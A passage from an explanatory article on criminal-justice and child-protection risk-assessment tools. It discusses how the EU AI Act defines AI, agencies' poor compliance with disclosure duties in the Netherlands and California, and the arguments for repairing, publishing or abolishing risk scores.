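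A broad definition of AI could extend the Act to ordinary statistical formulas in schools, banks and hospitals, though only some of those uses would be high-risk. A narrow definition would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though the Act expressly lists reoffending tools as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines lean towards the broad reading but are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. Until it does, authorities in the 27 member states may reach different conclusions.

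Bijlsma and colleagues add that a tool completed on paper is not "machine-based". A probation service could therefore take its tool outside the Act's scope by replacing the software with a printed form, even if every defendant's score stayed the same. A "high" rating has the same effect on a defendant whether a neural network, a regression or a committee chose the points. A court that wants protection against bad scores should require the same tests for every tool, whatever the Court of Justice decides.

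### Whether agencies obey existing duties

New duties help only if agencies carry them out, and their record so far is poor. The Dutch service had skipped the required data-protection assessments even for the three tools that the Inspectorate does not regard as AI. It had also not entered any of its four risk tools in the government's public register of algorithms. The Canadian prison service did not check whether its tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, and the Australian government did not disclose unfavourable evidence, although both already had a duty to do so.

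An agency can formally comply with a disclosure law and still miss a risk tool already in use. A 2023 California law required the state's technology department to list the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use, including those that assist decisions with significant effects in criminal justice. In 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that the department had asked the agencies and found no such systems. Yet California's prison department has for years scored prisoners' risk of reoffending with a tool that uses age, sex and criminal record.

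The legal definition covers systems that assist human decisions as well as those that replace them, so the prison department could not exclude its score just by arguing that staff make the decisions. The inventory's more likely weakness is that it relied on agencies to classify their own systems. An agency that calls its tool a form, a guideline or ordinary statistics can leave it out without hiding anything.

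An outside inspection worked better in the Netherlands, where within months the Inspectorate found faults that the service had missed for seven years.

### Repair, publish or abolish

Some people who accept that the tools have serious faults want to repair and regulate them, others want to publish every formula, and others want courts to stop using scores.

Regulation can require the tests described above, but it is slow. The Act's main duties will start more than three years after the EU adopted it, and OXREC kept producing scores for seven months after the Inspectorate's warning. A regulator therefore needs the power to suspend a tool while the agency repairs it.

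Publishing a tool is cheaper and quicker. In 2019 Idaho required the makers of pretrial tools to open them to public inspection and barred the makers from claiming trade secrecy in a criminal case. A court can buy a different tool if a company says it needs secrecy to recover its investment, and simple published formulas predict about as well as secret ones. Publication also creates little risk that defendants will manipulate their scores when the items are age and past convictions, which they cannot change.

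But publication alone did not protect anyone from OXREC's faults. Defence lawyers also need a simple way to run the calculation and enough time to do it.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group, promoted risk-assessment tools for years as an alternative to money bail. In February 2020 it urged courts to stop using them before trial, arguing that the tools' data reflect structural racism and that the tools could not be part of a fair system. More than 100 civil rights and community organisations had raised similar concerns in 2018.

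Judges read the same criminal records that the tools use, so biased data is a weaker reason to prefer unaided judges than it seems. Two other arguments for abolishing the tools are harder to answer. First, when the predicted violence is rare, most "high risk" ratings are wrong at any realistic level of accuracy, and an official score may make such a prediction look better founded than it is. Second, a legislature can put a tool to a harsher use after it has passed every test, as Louisiana's did with TIGER.

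The case for dropping risk scores depends on what would replace them. In November 2020 Californians voted down a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. Some civil rights groups opposed the law because of the scores, and the bail industry opposed it to protect its business. Money bail remained, so defendants' freedom still depended partly on their savings. For minor charges, automatic release of the kind Kentucky tried is a better alternative because it requires neither money nor a prediction about the individual.

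Abolishing scores everywhere would also remove some that may help, such as the child-protection scores that seemed to reduce injuries in the Colorado trial. The case for abolition is strongest where a score can keep somebody locked up because it predicts a rare event, and weakest where it directs help that a family can refuse. In between, the agency should have to prove that a tool passes the tests, and should stop using it until it can.
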